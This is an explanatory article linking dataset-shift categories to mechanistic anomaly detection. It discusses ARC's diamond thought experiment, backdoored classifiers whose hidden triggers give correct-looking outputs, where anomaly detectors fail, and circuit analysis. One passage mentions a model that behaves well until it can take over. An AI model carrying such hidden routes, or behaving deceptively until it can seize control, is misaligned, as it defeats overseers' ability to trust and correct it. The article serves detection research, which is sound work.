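# How covariate, label, concept and semantic shift relate to changes in a model's internal mechanism

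## What do dataset shift and mechanistic anomaly mean?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A classifier that works well in the hospital where engineers built it may work badly at a hospital in the next town. Researchers classify shifts by what changed in the data, largely because the remedy depends on the kind of change. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a younger and much smaller field that grew out of AI safety research. Its researchers examine one output at a time to determine whether the model reached that answer, even if it is correct, in the same way as in cases that people have reason to trust.

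A classifier might label chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". If X is the image and Y is the correct diagnosis, the joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every pairing of an image with a diagnosis. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift as any difference between this joint distribution in training and in use. They wanted to clear up confusion over terminology, because the same idea was also called "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and some published definitions of covariate shift contradicted others.

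### Which factor moves

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each kind of image is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each diagnosis given the image. P(Y) is how common the disease is, and P(X|Y) describes what images of sick or healthy patients look like. Most standard types of dataset shift are defined by a change in one factor of a pair, either P(X) and P(Y|X) or P(Y) and P(X|Y), while the other factor stays fixed.

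Covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable) is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, if the hospital opens a geriatric ward, images of old lungs become more common, but a given image still warrants the same diagnosis. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with a single number as input. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2 and the inputs encountered in use cluster around −1 and 1, but the probability of the positive class at each point does not change.

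Label shift is a change in the class frequencies P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, an outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing how the lungs of pneumonia patients look. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) call it prior probability shift and list seven other names for it.

An outbreak generally changes P(Y|X), even though the disease itself hasn't changed. Suppose that a faint shadow appears in 30% of pneumonia images and in 3% of the others. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow a 34% chance of having it. If the outbreak raises the share to 20%, that chance rises to 71%, so the best guess for an identical image changes from no pneumonia to pneumonia. González and colleagues note, however, that P(Y|X) stays the same where the two classes never produce similar inputs, and the change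 then satisfies the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, when the radiologists tighten their criteria, some shadows that used to count as pneumonia no longer do. The concept shift is "pure" if the distribution of images, P(X), stays the same. Both can change together, as when a virus mutates and begins to cause different symptoms, an example González and colleagues mention. Unlike in label shift, P(X|Y) also changes, because the patients labelled "pneumonia" under the new criteria are a different group with different images.

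The table adapts the fuller one that González and colleagues give.

| Shift | P(X) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | may change | usually changes | stays |
| Label | changes | changes | stays | changes, unless the classes never overlap |
| Pure concept | stays | may change | changes | changes |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues added a restriction that later writers mostly ignore. They allow covariate shift only where the inputs cause the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent, and label shift only where the label causes the inputs. In medical diagnosis the disease causes the symptoms, so by this definition a pneumonia classifier could never suffer covariate shift, although people in medical imaging do use the term for such cases. In most deployments the new images are available but the correct diagnoses are not,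 and Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, points out that nobody can then tell in advance whether covariate shift or label shift has occurred. Knowing the causal direction is still one way to choose between the two assumptions.

The taxonomy is also coarse. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) adds a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. This distinguishes a change in the patients (population shift) from a change in the scanner, its resolution or its contrast (acquisition shift). Both would otherwise appear as a change in the images.

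Whether a shift is covariate also depends on what X is. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that covariate shift can stop holding when part of the input is discarded, whereas label shift always survives. Suppose a blood marker runs higher in sick patients, and after deployment readings rise across the population, but each reading still indicates the same probability of sickness. This is covariate shift if X is the full reading. If X is only whether the reading exceeds a threshold, P(Y|X) changes, because patients above the threshold are now further above it and so are more often sick. A neural network also discards information as it processes an input, so a shift that is purely covariate in the image may not be purely covariate in the network's later layers.

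### New classes and unfamiliar appearances

So far, the set of possible diagnoses has stayed fixed. Semantic shift occurs when inputs come from classes that were absent from training, as when the pneumonia classifier receives an image of a collapsed lung. The classifier has only two possible answers, so it will still give one of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats semantic shift as the central problem of out-of-distribution detection, the field that tries to flag inputs on which a model should make no prediction.

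Semantic shift is mathematically different from label shift, although it may look like an extreme case in which a class's frequency rises from zero. González and colleagues describe a recogniser that learned the handwritten digits 0 to 9 and then receives only 0s and 1s. This is still ordinary label shift, even though eight classes have vanished. The reverse case, in which new classes appear, is not ordinary label shift. Much of the theory of dataset shift works by reweighting the training data to resemble the data in use, which assumes that anything that can happen in use had some probability in training. If the training data contain no examples of a collapsed lung, reweighting cannot add any.

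The meaning of "semantic shift" varies between papers. In work on detection it usually means the appearance of new classes, as it does in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for a changed relationship between input and target, which is closer to concept shift. Yang and colleagues write "semantic (label) shift", which can be confused with a change in class frequencies.

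Detection researchers further divide unfamiliar inputs by how unfamiliar they are. Near out-of-distribution inputs closely resemble the training data, and far ones plainly do not. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near datasets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far datasets also have an obviously different style. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), equates near with hard and far with easy. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, describes an earlier evaluation in which unseen diseases were near and entirely different organs were far. It also reports that Hong and colleagues doubt that the distinction between a known class with a changed appearance and a near unknown class fully applies to medicine. The distinction can be hard to draw because doctors sometimes disagree about whether an odd-looking pneumonia is a variant or a new disease.

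This same literature also uses "covariate shift" more loosely. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes two independent kinds of change. The categories can change, as when a car's system encounters its first bicycle, or other features can change while the categories stay the same, as when the car drives at night. The second kind is called covariate shift. Yang and colleagues include style changes and even adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) goes furthest, defining covariate shift as an input image with at least one covariate, such as image quality or acquisition protocol, that differs from every training sample.

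In a strict covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, and no individual image has to be unusual. For example, the geriatric ward sends the classifier more images of older patients' lungs, each of which could have appeared in training. The term is also used more loosely for a single image from a new scanner, without checking that P(Y|X) stayed the same. Such an image is better called a "covariate-shifted input", meaning an input of a known class that looks different from the training images.

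### Mixtures

Real shifts rarely fit a single category. A new hospital tends to have different scanners and different patients, with different rates of disease. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) built a method to distinguish prevalence shift (the medical term for label shift) from covariate shift and from mixtures of the two, and tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had mentioned shifts in which both factors change, but only for completeness, describing them as rare and, for the time being, impossible to solve.

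That verdict was too pessimistic for at least one family of mixtures. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, proposed to treat biases in the inputs and the labels together. Write p for the training distribution and q for the distribution in use. The shift is factorizable if

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = h(x) · g(y)

so that the change in how often a pair occurs is one weight for the image times one weight for the diagnosis. If g is constant, this is plain covariate shift, and if h is constant, it is plain label shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, shows that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or to the same two kinds in the opposite order. An outbreak that coincides with the opening of the geriatric ward could be of this kind.

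Many shifts are not factorizable. Suppose the hospital buys a portable scanner and uses it only for the sickest patients. Grainy images with pneumonia become more common but grainy images without it do not, and no product of an image weight and a diagnosis weight can reproduce that change. Tasche showed that even when a shift is factorizable, the new images alone do not determine which shift took place. Identifying it also requires diagnoses from the new hospital or some further assumption.

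### The diamond in the vault

These definitions involve only the data. P(X, Y) describes images and correct diagnoses and would be the same if nobody had ever trained a classifier, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection starts with the model.

A trained neural network has fixed numerical weights. When it receives an image, it computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which make up its internal state. The mechanism behind an output is the part of the computation that accounts for it, and one output can have several possible mechanisms. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, illustrate this with an image classifier that has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and a particular trigger activates. The classifier may answer "airplane" because the picture has the features of an airplane or because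 it contains a small checkerboard pattern. They write that one can check an answer against the truth where the truth is available, but that there is no principled way to determine whether normal or anomalous internal mechanisms produced it.

The thought experiment that motivates the field comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model internally represents about the world. In the thought experiment, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. In a large set of past cases, the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. The model now predicts that the diamond will appear on camera again under a new plan of action. This could be because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because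 someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake in its place.

ARC proposes finding the explanation that covers the past cases and testing whether it still applies. The diamond looks stable on camera because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that does not change. If a thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the picture is just as stable, but this explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms did change. ARC argues that it fails even for a replica that is perfect down to the last atom, because the usual reason for stability is that small disturbances do not dislodge the atoms, and here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave no trace. On this view, an action after which the diamond still appears for the normal reason is plausibly just an action that does not steal it. Mechanistic anomaly detection is therefore the task of determining whether an output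 was produced for the normal reason.

ARC defines the general task using a function f that turns an input into a number (such as how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond) and a set D of ordinary inputs on which f varies around its average. Given a new input x\*, the task is to determine how much of the gap between f(x\*) and that average comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new reasons. A post about experimental work in the field, mostly by Erik Jenner, describes a setup with a model, a distribution of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a distribution of untrusted inputs to classify as normal or anomalous. The detector's builder has the model and a sample of trusted inputs, called the trusted set. They may also have untrusted inputs, but these aren't labelled as normal or anomalous.

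A mechanistic anomaly is an output produced by a mechanism that does not account for the model's behaviour on the trusted set. This is more a description than a definition, because neither "mechanism" nor "account for" has an agreed mathematical meaning. Jenner states that no generally accepted formal definition of anomalous mechanisms exists and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC acknowledges that it has no adequate notion of "explanation". Keenan and colleagues (2026) frame the task as distinguishing mechanisms consistent with the trusted set from mechanisms absent from it. They then compute how closely the model's loss on a new input moves with its loss on trusted examples when they perturb the weights. This may well be a good proxy, but it does not settle what a mechanism is. Dataset shift, by contrast, has exact definitions, and the difficulty is in checking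 whether they hold.

### Two senses of "mechanism"

"Mechanism" also has an older meaning, the process in the world that generates the data. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift*, calls the division into covariate, label and concept shift "mechanistic" because it describes mathematically how the generation of the data changes, not how the inside of a network changes.

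*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) makes the clash worse by using "mechanistic anomaly" for a data point whose causal process has changed. It contrasts this with a measurement anomaly, in which the process ran as usual but the value was recorded wrongly. If a pressure gauge in a factory gives a strange reading, the gauge may be broken or the pressure may really have changed. A real change in pressure affects whatever depends on the pressure, while a broken gauge affects only the reading. The paper uses this difference to tell the two cases apart.

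In the vault example, a thief who takes the diamond and loops the camera footage causes a mechanistic anomaly in Suhr and colleagues' sense (in the diamond's location) and a measurement anomaly (in the footage). There is also a mechanistic anomaly in ARC's sense only if the model uses a different computation than before to predict a safe-looking diamond. ARC hopes that it does, since a model good enough to predict doctored footage presumably has to represent the doctoring somewhere, but the theft does not guarantee this. From here on, "mechanism" without qualification means the computation inside the model.

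### A population and a single input

A dataset shift is a difference between two distributions, so strictly speaking no individual X-ray can be "label-shifted". When an outbreak causes label shift, each X-ray could still have arrived in an ordinary week, and only the proportions of the labels change. A mechanistic anomaly is a property of a single input, relative to a particular model and a particular trusted set. The same X-ray can be anomalous for a classifier with a backdoor and normal for a clean one.

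An unusual input is therefore different from an unusual computation. ARC explicitly wants to find outliers in how the model handles an input, and says that a model might behave anomalously on an innocuous input or normally on a strange one. For example, a blurred X-ray from an old scanner may go through the same computation as a sharp one. Some dataset shifts cannot affect a model's internal state at all, so they can occur without a mechanistic anomaly.

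Dataset shift and mechanistic anomaly are connected through the trusted set, which is a sample from some population. If it consists of a thousand X-rays from one scanner in one winter, "normal" means whatever the model did on those images. The first patient from the geriatric ward might then trigger a computation that the model never used on the trusted set, even though nothing is wrong with the patient or the answer. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such a case.

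## What can a shift in the data change inside a model with fixed weights?

Engineers usually stop training a classifier before they deploy it, so its weights stay fixed while the patients, scanners and diseases around it change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. For several months the classifier predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients. Then, in one week of January, it predicts pneumonia for 5%. Because the classifier is the same, the distribution of the X-rays must have changed.

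The same reasoning applies to everything the classifier computes on the way to its answer. Let g be the computation from the input up to some layer. If the weights are fixed and nothing in the computation is random, the internal state at that layer is

a = g(x)

and the same image always produces the same activations. The training process matters only through the weights it left behind. ARC makes this point when it says that the weights "screen off" the training process, so that an explanation of the model's behaviour needs only the weights and the inputs. The correct diagnosis Y does not appear in the formula either. It can affect the internal state only by affecting what the image looks like.

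A toy model makes the consequences easier to follow. Its input has three parts:

- The signal s is 1 if the X-ray contains the shadow typical of pneumonia, and 0 otherwise.
- The tag t is 1 if there is a small sticker in the corner of the image, and 0 otherwise.
- The nuisance n stands for everything else in the image, such as its brightness.

The first layer keeps s and t and discards n, so the internal state is a = (s, t). The output is "s or t", so the model predicts pneumonia if at least one of the two is 1. In training no image had a sticker, so t was always 0, and the correct answer was always s. On those images the model gives the same output as one that computes s alone. An attacker may have planted the route through t, or training may have left it there because it caused no errors on the training data. ARC gives a similar example for language models, in which a model may answer yes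 to whether at least one of two propositions is true either because it treats the first as true or because it treats the second as true.

### How far the activations can shift

Let g be the function that maps an input to the model's internal state. The probability that the state falls in a given set is the probability that g maps the input into that set. So if two populations of images have the same distribution, their activations also have the same distribution at every layer.

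The activations of the two populations can differ by at most as much as the populations themselves. The difference can be measured, for example, by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two populations give to any single event. Each event in the activations corresponds to an event in the images. For instance, neuron 12 is above 3 exactly when the image is one of those that push it above 3. The largest gap among events in the activations therefore cannot exceed the largest gap among events in the images. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves for a family of measures of difference.

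The gap between two populations can also vanish completely inside the model. Suppose that n is 0 in every image the toy model was trained on and 1 in every image from a new scanner. The two populations have no image in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the largest possible value. The internal state (s, t) still has the same distribution in both, because the first layer discards n.

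The inequality limits how well anyone could tell the two populations apart, but not how far the activations move. A network can turn a change in a few pixels into a large displacement in a later layer. The inequality also concerns an ideal detector with unlimited data, and a practical detector may work better on a model's outputs than on raw images. Lipton and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They removed a fraction of the 5s from a small network's training and validation data, then tried to detect that the test data had a different mix of digits. When they removed half of the 5s, a statistical test on the network's outputs detected the difference more often than a leading test on the images. The outputs contain no information that the images lack, but they have far fewer dimensions, and tests for differences between distributions get much weaker as dimensions are added.

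For language models, the inequality becomes an equality. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) notes that a map that never gives two inputs the same output leaves the difference between distributions unchanged, because the input can always be recovered from the output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard transformer language models have this property with probability one, meaning that different prompts have different internal states at their last token, if the initial weights are random and training takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

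In the proof, the squared distance between the states of two prompts is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights. Such a function is zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the space of weights. The first case cannot hold, because some weights separate the two prompts. Random initial weights fall outside the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient steps do not move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions, using a threshold of 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

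So an extra space at the end of a prompt changes the internal state, even if it doesn't affect the answer. The toy model does the same if its first layer also passes on n, so that a = (s, t, n), while the output is still "s or t". The new scanner then changes the distribution of the internal state as much as it changes the images, although the model computes every answer as before. This is a serious problem for anomaly detectors that look for unfamiliar activations, because activations can shift while the mechanism stays the same, and in language models they do so with every shift in the prompts.

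### A change in the correct answers leaves no trace

In a pure concept shift, P(X) stays the same, so the distribution of the internal state does too. When the radiologists tighten their criteria, the classifier's computation doesn't change, but some of its answers become wrong.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested whether four monitors would detect a change in outcomes alone, using about 1.37 million consumer loans made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple classifier to predict defaults on the 2008 loans, then kept its weights fixed. The monitors compared each later year with 2008, using the borrowers' data, the model's scores and its confidence. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of some loans, 3% of them in 2009 and rising to 25% from 2013 on, but left the borrowers' data unchanged. In every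 year, all the monitors gave exactly the same readings as without the flips. Solozobov acknowledges that this is more a check on the code than a discovery, since the monitors never use the outcomes. The monitors did respond to changes in the borrowers, which were large enough to put all four above their alarm thresholds from 2012 on, even without the flips.

Researchers who monitor data streams call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) therefore considers only virtual drift when no labels are available. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also counts mixtures of the two as detectable, but they can be detected only through the change in P(X). Solozobov also tested such a mixture, adding the same noise to the borrowers' data with and without flipped outcomes, and the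 readings were identical.

Solozobov nevertheless suggests that disagreement between several models could reveal a concept shift. This seems mistaken if all the models have fixed weights, because their disagreement also depends only on the input, so its distribution cannot change while P(X) stays the same. It could work if someone kept retraining one of the models on recent outcomes, but detecting the shift would then depend on those new labels.

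### Label shift only changes the proportions

Under label shift the images of each class look as they did before, so the activations for each class also have the same distribution as before. Lipton and colleagues prove this for a model's outputs, and their proof works for any layer. The overall distribution of the internal state is

q(a) = Σ q(y) p(a|y)

where p refers to training, q to use, and the sum runs over the classes. An outbreak makes the activations typical of pneumonia more common and those typical of healthy lungs rarer. It adds no new kind. In the toy model the state (1, 0) becomes more frequent and (0, 0) less frequent.

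The model may still become less accurate. In the earlier example of the faint shadow, an outbreak reversed the best guess for the same image. A model with fixed weights still gives its old answer for that image, which is now a worse guess even though the mechanism that produces it hasn't changed.

Since label shift only reweights familiar cases, there is a limit to how much it can disturb an anomaly detector. Suppose that a detector reads the internal state and sometimes flags a normal input by mistake. Let r(y) be the share of inputs from class y that it flags. Its false positive rate was Σ p(y) r(y) in training and is now

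Σ q(y) r(y) = Σ [q(y)/p(y)] p(y) r(y) ≤ max q(y)/p(y) × Σ p(y) r(y)

so it rises at most by the factor max q(y)/p(y), the largest factor by which any class has become more common. If the classes go from 50/50 to 90/10, this factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A detector that used to flag 1% of normal inputs now flags at most 1.8%. It reaches this limit if all its mistakes were in the class that grew. If they were all in the class that shrank, the rate falls to 0.2%.

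Total variation distance would give a much weaker guarantee here than the bound based on ratios, because only the ratio bound scales with the original false positive rate. The distance between 50/50 and 90/10 is 0.4, which guarantees only that the false positive rate will not exceed 41%.

The same bound applies to real anomalies and any other property that the input and the fixed weights determine. If a hidden route produces one output in a million in training, it produces at most 1.8 in a million after this label shift.

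The bound is loose when a rare class becomes common. If the true rate of pneumonia went from 0.1% to 5%, the factor would be 50. The bound also refers to the population the trusted set was drawn from, which a small trusted set can misrepresent. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 1,000 X-rays has a 37% chance of containing no pneumonia. A detector built on such a sample may flag every pneumonia patient, and the sample would not show that r(y) is high for this class. If pneumonia then became more common, the extra flags would come from a gap in the trusted set that existed before the shift.

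### Covariate shift, inside and outside the training data

There is a matching bound for covariate shift, with the ratio for inputs in place of the ratio for classes:

false positive rate in use ≤ max q(x)/p(x) × false positive rate in training

For example, suppose the new geriatric ward raises the share of patients over 80 from 10% to 40%, while the images within each age group look as before. No image becomes more than four times as common, so the false positive rate can at most quadruple. The bound for label shift is a special case. If only the class frequencies change, a more general formula by Tasche implies that q(x)/p(x) is an average of the class ratios, weighted by each class's probability given the image, so it cannot exceed the largest class ratio.

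The factor cannot be made smaller without knowing more about the detector. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions equals the largest ratio between their densities. So for some detector, the false positive rate rises by that factor or one arbitrarily close to it.

All this assumes that the new images could have occurred in training. If q(x) is positive where p(x) is zero, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. In the toy model, a detector that flags an image whenever n = 1 has a false positive rate of zero in training, where n is always 0. With the new scanner n is always 1, so the detector flags everything and its false positive rate is 100%. No finite factor can bound that increase, because any finite multiple of zero is zero. The training data did not constrain what the detector would do with such images.

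A detector that reads activations requires only that the new *internal states* could have occurred in training, which is a weaker condition. If the first layer discards n, the new scanner produces only familiar states, and a detector confined to those states keeps its old false positive rate. If the layer passes n on, as language models do with every detail of a prompt, the false positive rate can change. People read activations instead of inputs partly because they hope good models suppress irrelevant detail, which the mathematics allows but does not guarantee.

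A bound can be finite and correct but still too loose to rule out any false positive rate that would worry a user. Tasche points out that an event can be possible in training but so improbable that people would regard it as impossible. The ratios also multiply across independent features in an image. If a hundred such features each become 1.2 times as common, an image with all of them becomes about 83 million times as common.

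### Recovering the class frequencies from the answers

Label shift doesn't change how the model behaves on each class, so one can calculate the new class frequencies from the model's answers alone. Lipton and colleagues call their method black-box shift estimation because it doesn't require examining the inside of the model.

Suppose that a pneumonia classifier was trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. On labelled images held back from training, it predicts pneumonia for 90% of the sick (its hit rate) and for 20% of the healthy (its false alarm rate). In use it predicts pneumonia for 76% of all patients. If π is the true share of sick patients, then

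0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76

which gives 0.7π = 0.56 and π = 0.8. The true rate is 80%, slightly more than the classifier's own count. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, so long as its error rates are known. With more than two classes the single equation becomes a system of linear equations, whose coefficients form the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model gives each answer to each class.

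The method assumes that only the class frequencies have changed, that every class that occurs in use also occurred in training, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. In the example, the matrix is invertible only if the hit rate and the false alarm rate differ. A classifier that predicts pneumonia for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy would give the same count of predicted cases whatever the true rate of pneumonia.

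Lipton and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the model's answers have. Without the first assumption, a change in the answers still proves that P(X) has changed, but we can't tell how from the answers alone. The observed 76% would also result if half of the patients were still sick and a new scanner had raised the false alarm rate from 20% to 62%. A change in class frequencies would leave the classifier's responses to each class as they were, whereas with the new scanner it would respond differently to healthy patients, possibly for a new reason.

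As a further check, Lipton and colleagues propose reweighting the training images by the estimated frequencies and comparing the result with the new images on some set of features. If the two differ by more than chance can explain, label shift alone does not account for the change. The features can be of any kind, including the activations of a hidden layer. In the toy model, no reweighting of the training states (0, 0) and (1, 0) can produce the state (0, 1), so an image with a sticker but no signal would fail the check. But a failure does not necessarily mean a new mechanism, because a layer that passes on n would also fail when the scanner changes.

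### Seven cases in the toy model

The table applies each kind of change to the toy model whose first layer discards n. "Route" means the part of the input that accounts for the output.

| Case | Internal state (s, t) | Route to the output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (0, 0) or (1, 0) | signal present or absent | yes |
| Label shift: s = 1 more often | the same two states in new proportions | as in training | yes |
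| Nuisance shift: new values of n | same states, same proportions | as in training | yes |
| Concept shift: the correct answer is now the opposite of s | same states, same proportions | as in training | no |
| New class with s = t = 0 | (0, 0) | as for a healthy patient | no |
| Tag alone: s = 0, t = 1 | (0, 1), never seen in training | tag | no |
| Tag with signal: s = t = 1 | (1, 1), never seen in training | signal and tag, each sufficient | yes |

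The new class could be a collapsed lung that shows up only in n, the part of the image that the model discards. The model predicts "no pneumonia", which is true, but it has no label for a collapsed lung.

Whether a model's answer is correct is a poor guide to the mechanism that produced it. Under concept shift and with the new class, the model gives a wrong answer through its usual mechanism. When the sticker and the shadow appear together, it gives the right answer, but the sticker is a second reason for that answer, one that played no role in training. Removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that removes one thing at a time would find no cause. It is also unclear whether this case counts as a mechanistic anomaly, since the shadow, the normal reason, would have been enough.

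The usual classification of dataset shift is not a good guide to the route either. If doctors judge by the shadow and ignore stickers, the appearance of stickers changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). The two cases with a tag and the nuisance shift are then all covariate shifts, although only the tag opens a new route. It does so because of the model's weights. For a model that computes only s, the sticker would be another nuisance.

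In this small example, a new route always comes with a new internal state. This holds more generally if the internal state includes all the model's activations, because two inputs with identical activations go through the same computation and so cannot have different mechanisms. But the internal state can change without a change in mechanism, as the example of the extra space in a prompt shows.

### When the state depends on more than the input

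The formula a = g(x) holds only if the weights stay fixed, the model keeps no memory and nothing is random. Deployed systems often violate at least one of these conditions.

Retraining replaces g with another function. If the hospital retrains its classifier under the new diagnostic criteria, the concept shift changes the weights, so the same image may produce different activations. The hospital then has to run the trusted set through the new model before using it as a reference again.

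Memory makes a model's internal state depend on earlier inputs. A language model in a long conversation, or an agent that keeps notes, may respond differently to the same question at different times. The argument still holds if the conversation and notes count as part of x. But x then includes any feedback about which answers were correct and any prompt that redefines the task, so a change in the correct answers may also change P(X).

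Language models usually sample each word from a probability distribution and add it to the input for the next step, so the same prompt can lead to different internal states. The bounds still hold if this sampling noise follows the same distribution in training and in use, because van Erven and Harremoës prove the data processing inequality for noisy processing too.

That condition can fail even when the model always picks the most probable word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each step. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The model's internal state for a given prompt therefore depends slightly on how busy the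 server is, and the distribution of internal states can shift between day and night even if the distribution of prompts stays the same. These rounding differences are mostly tiny, but they can be enough to change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

A stronger dependence arises in networks that normalise each input using the average of its batch. During an outbreak, the batch contains more sick patients, so the activations for a given healthy patient also change. Label shift then changes more than the proportions of familiar cases, and neither the bound of 1.8 nor black-box shift estimation applies. Engineers can avoid this by using averages saved from training.

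### Unusual inputs and unusual handling

Paul Christiano, writing for ARC, distinguishes an unusual input from unusual handling. This gives four combinations, shown here with examples from the toy model.

| | Usual handling | Unusual handling |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | a typical X-ray without a tag | a typical X-ray in which a single altered pixel acts as the tag |
| **Unusual input** | an X-ray from a new scanner | an X-ray with a conspicuous sticker as the tag |

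Label shift and pure concept shift stay in the top left cell because they bring only familiar images. The new class with s = t = 0 belongs in the bottom left because its images are unfamiliar but the model handles them like a healthy patient's. An ordinary out-of-distribution detector is meant to separate the rows, and a mechanistic anomaly detector is meant to separate the columns. The out-of-distribution detector would flag images from the new scanner but probably miss the altered pixel.

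The unusual handling in the top right cell is consistent with the argument about fixed weights. It means that the internal state rarely or never occurs on trusted inputs, so the input must belong to a set that is also rare among them, and it does, because images with that particular pixel altered are rare. But every X-ray belongs to countless rare sets, if only because no two are identical, and by any general measure of similarity the altered image is closer to the original than two ordinary X-rays are to each other. Finding out that this pixel matters and the others do not requires looking at the weights or at what the model computes with them.

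## When inputs of a known kind look different, does the model still work in the same way?

Suppose a model learned to add two numbers during training and now receives numbers larger than any it has seen. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, gave this example in an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan. If the model adds the larger numbers with the algorithm it already learned, Xu doesn't want a detector to flag the result. Xu hopes many unfamiliar inputs are like this. Almost every news story is new in some way, but a model that writes news reports doesn't behave erratically on each one, presumably because it ignores most of the details and applies reasoning that works for many stories.

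Xu admits that this is hand-wavy, and Filan was sceptical. Filan argued that someone who takes up a new board game reasons as before only at a very abstract level, and that at that level a model that behaves well until it can take over is also doing the same thing throughout. So saying that a model uses "the same algorithm" means little unless we specify a level of description and a test. Researchers who reverse-engineer neural networks have several tests, which can give opposite results on the same model.

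### Finding circuits and comparing them

Most language models are transformers, which consist of attention heads (components that move information from one word to another) and MLP blocks (components that process the information at each word). Each component takes in the sum of all earlier components' outputs and adds its own output to that sum. A graph can represent this structure, with the components as nodes and an edge wherever one component uses another's output. A circuit is a small part of this graph that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task.

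*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

The main tool for finding circuits is activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

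1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and the researchers store all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar prompt that lacks the relevant information. For example, a third name may replace the second "John", so that no name occurs twice.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the original prompt again, but the researchers overwrite one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. The rest of the model computes as usual.

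If the output now favors "Mary" less strongly, the component contributed to the answer. Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. The ACDC method automates this idea for individual edges. It removes each edge whose replacement barely changes the output, and the remaining edges form the circuit.

Researchers can then compare the structure of two circuits by their overlap, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, their overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. To compare function, researchers can use a transfer test. They take a circuit found on one kind of input, run the model on another kind while replacing everything outside the circuit with corrupted or average values, and check whether the circuit still works.

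### The same heads with extra inputs

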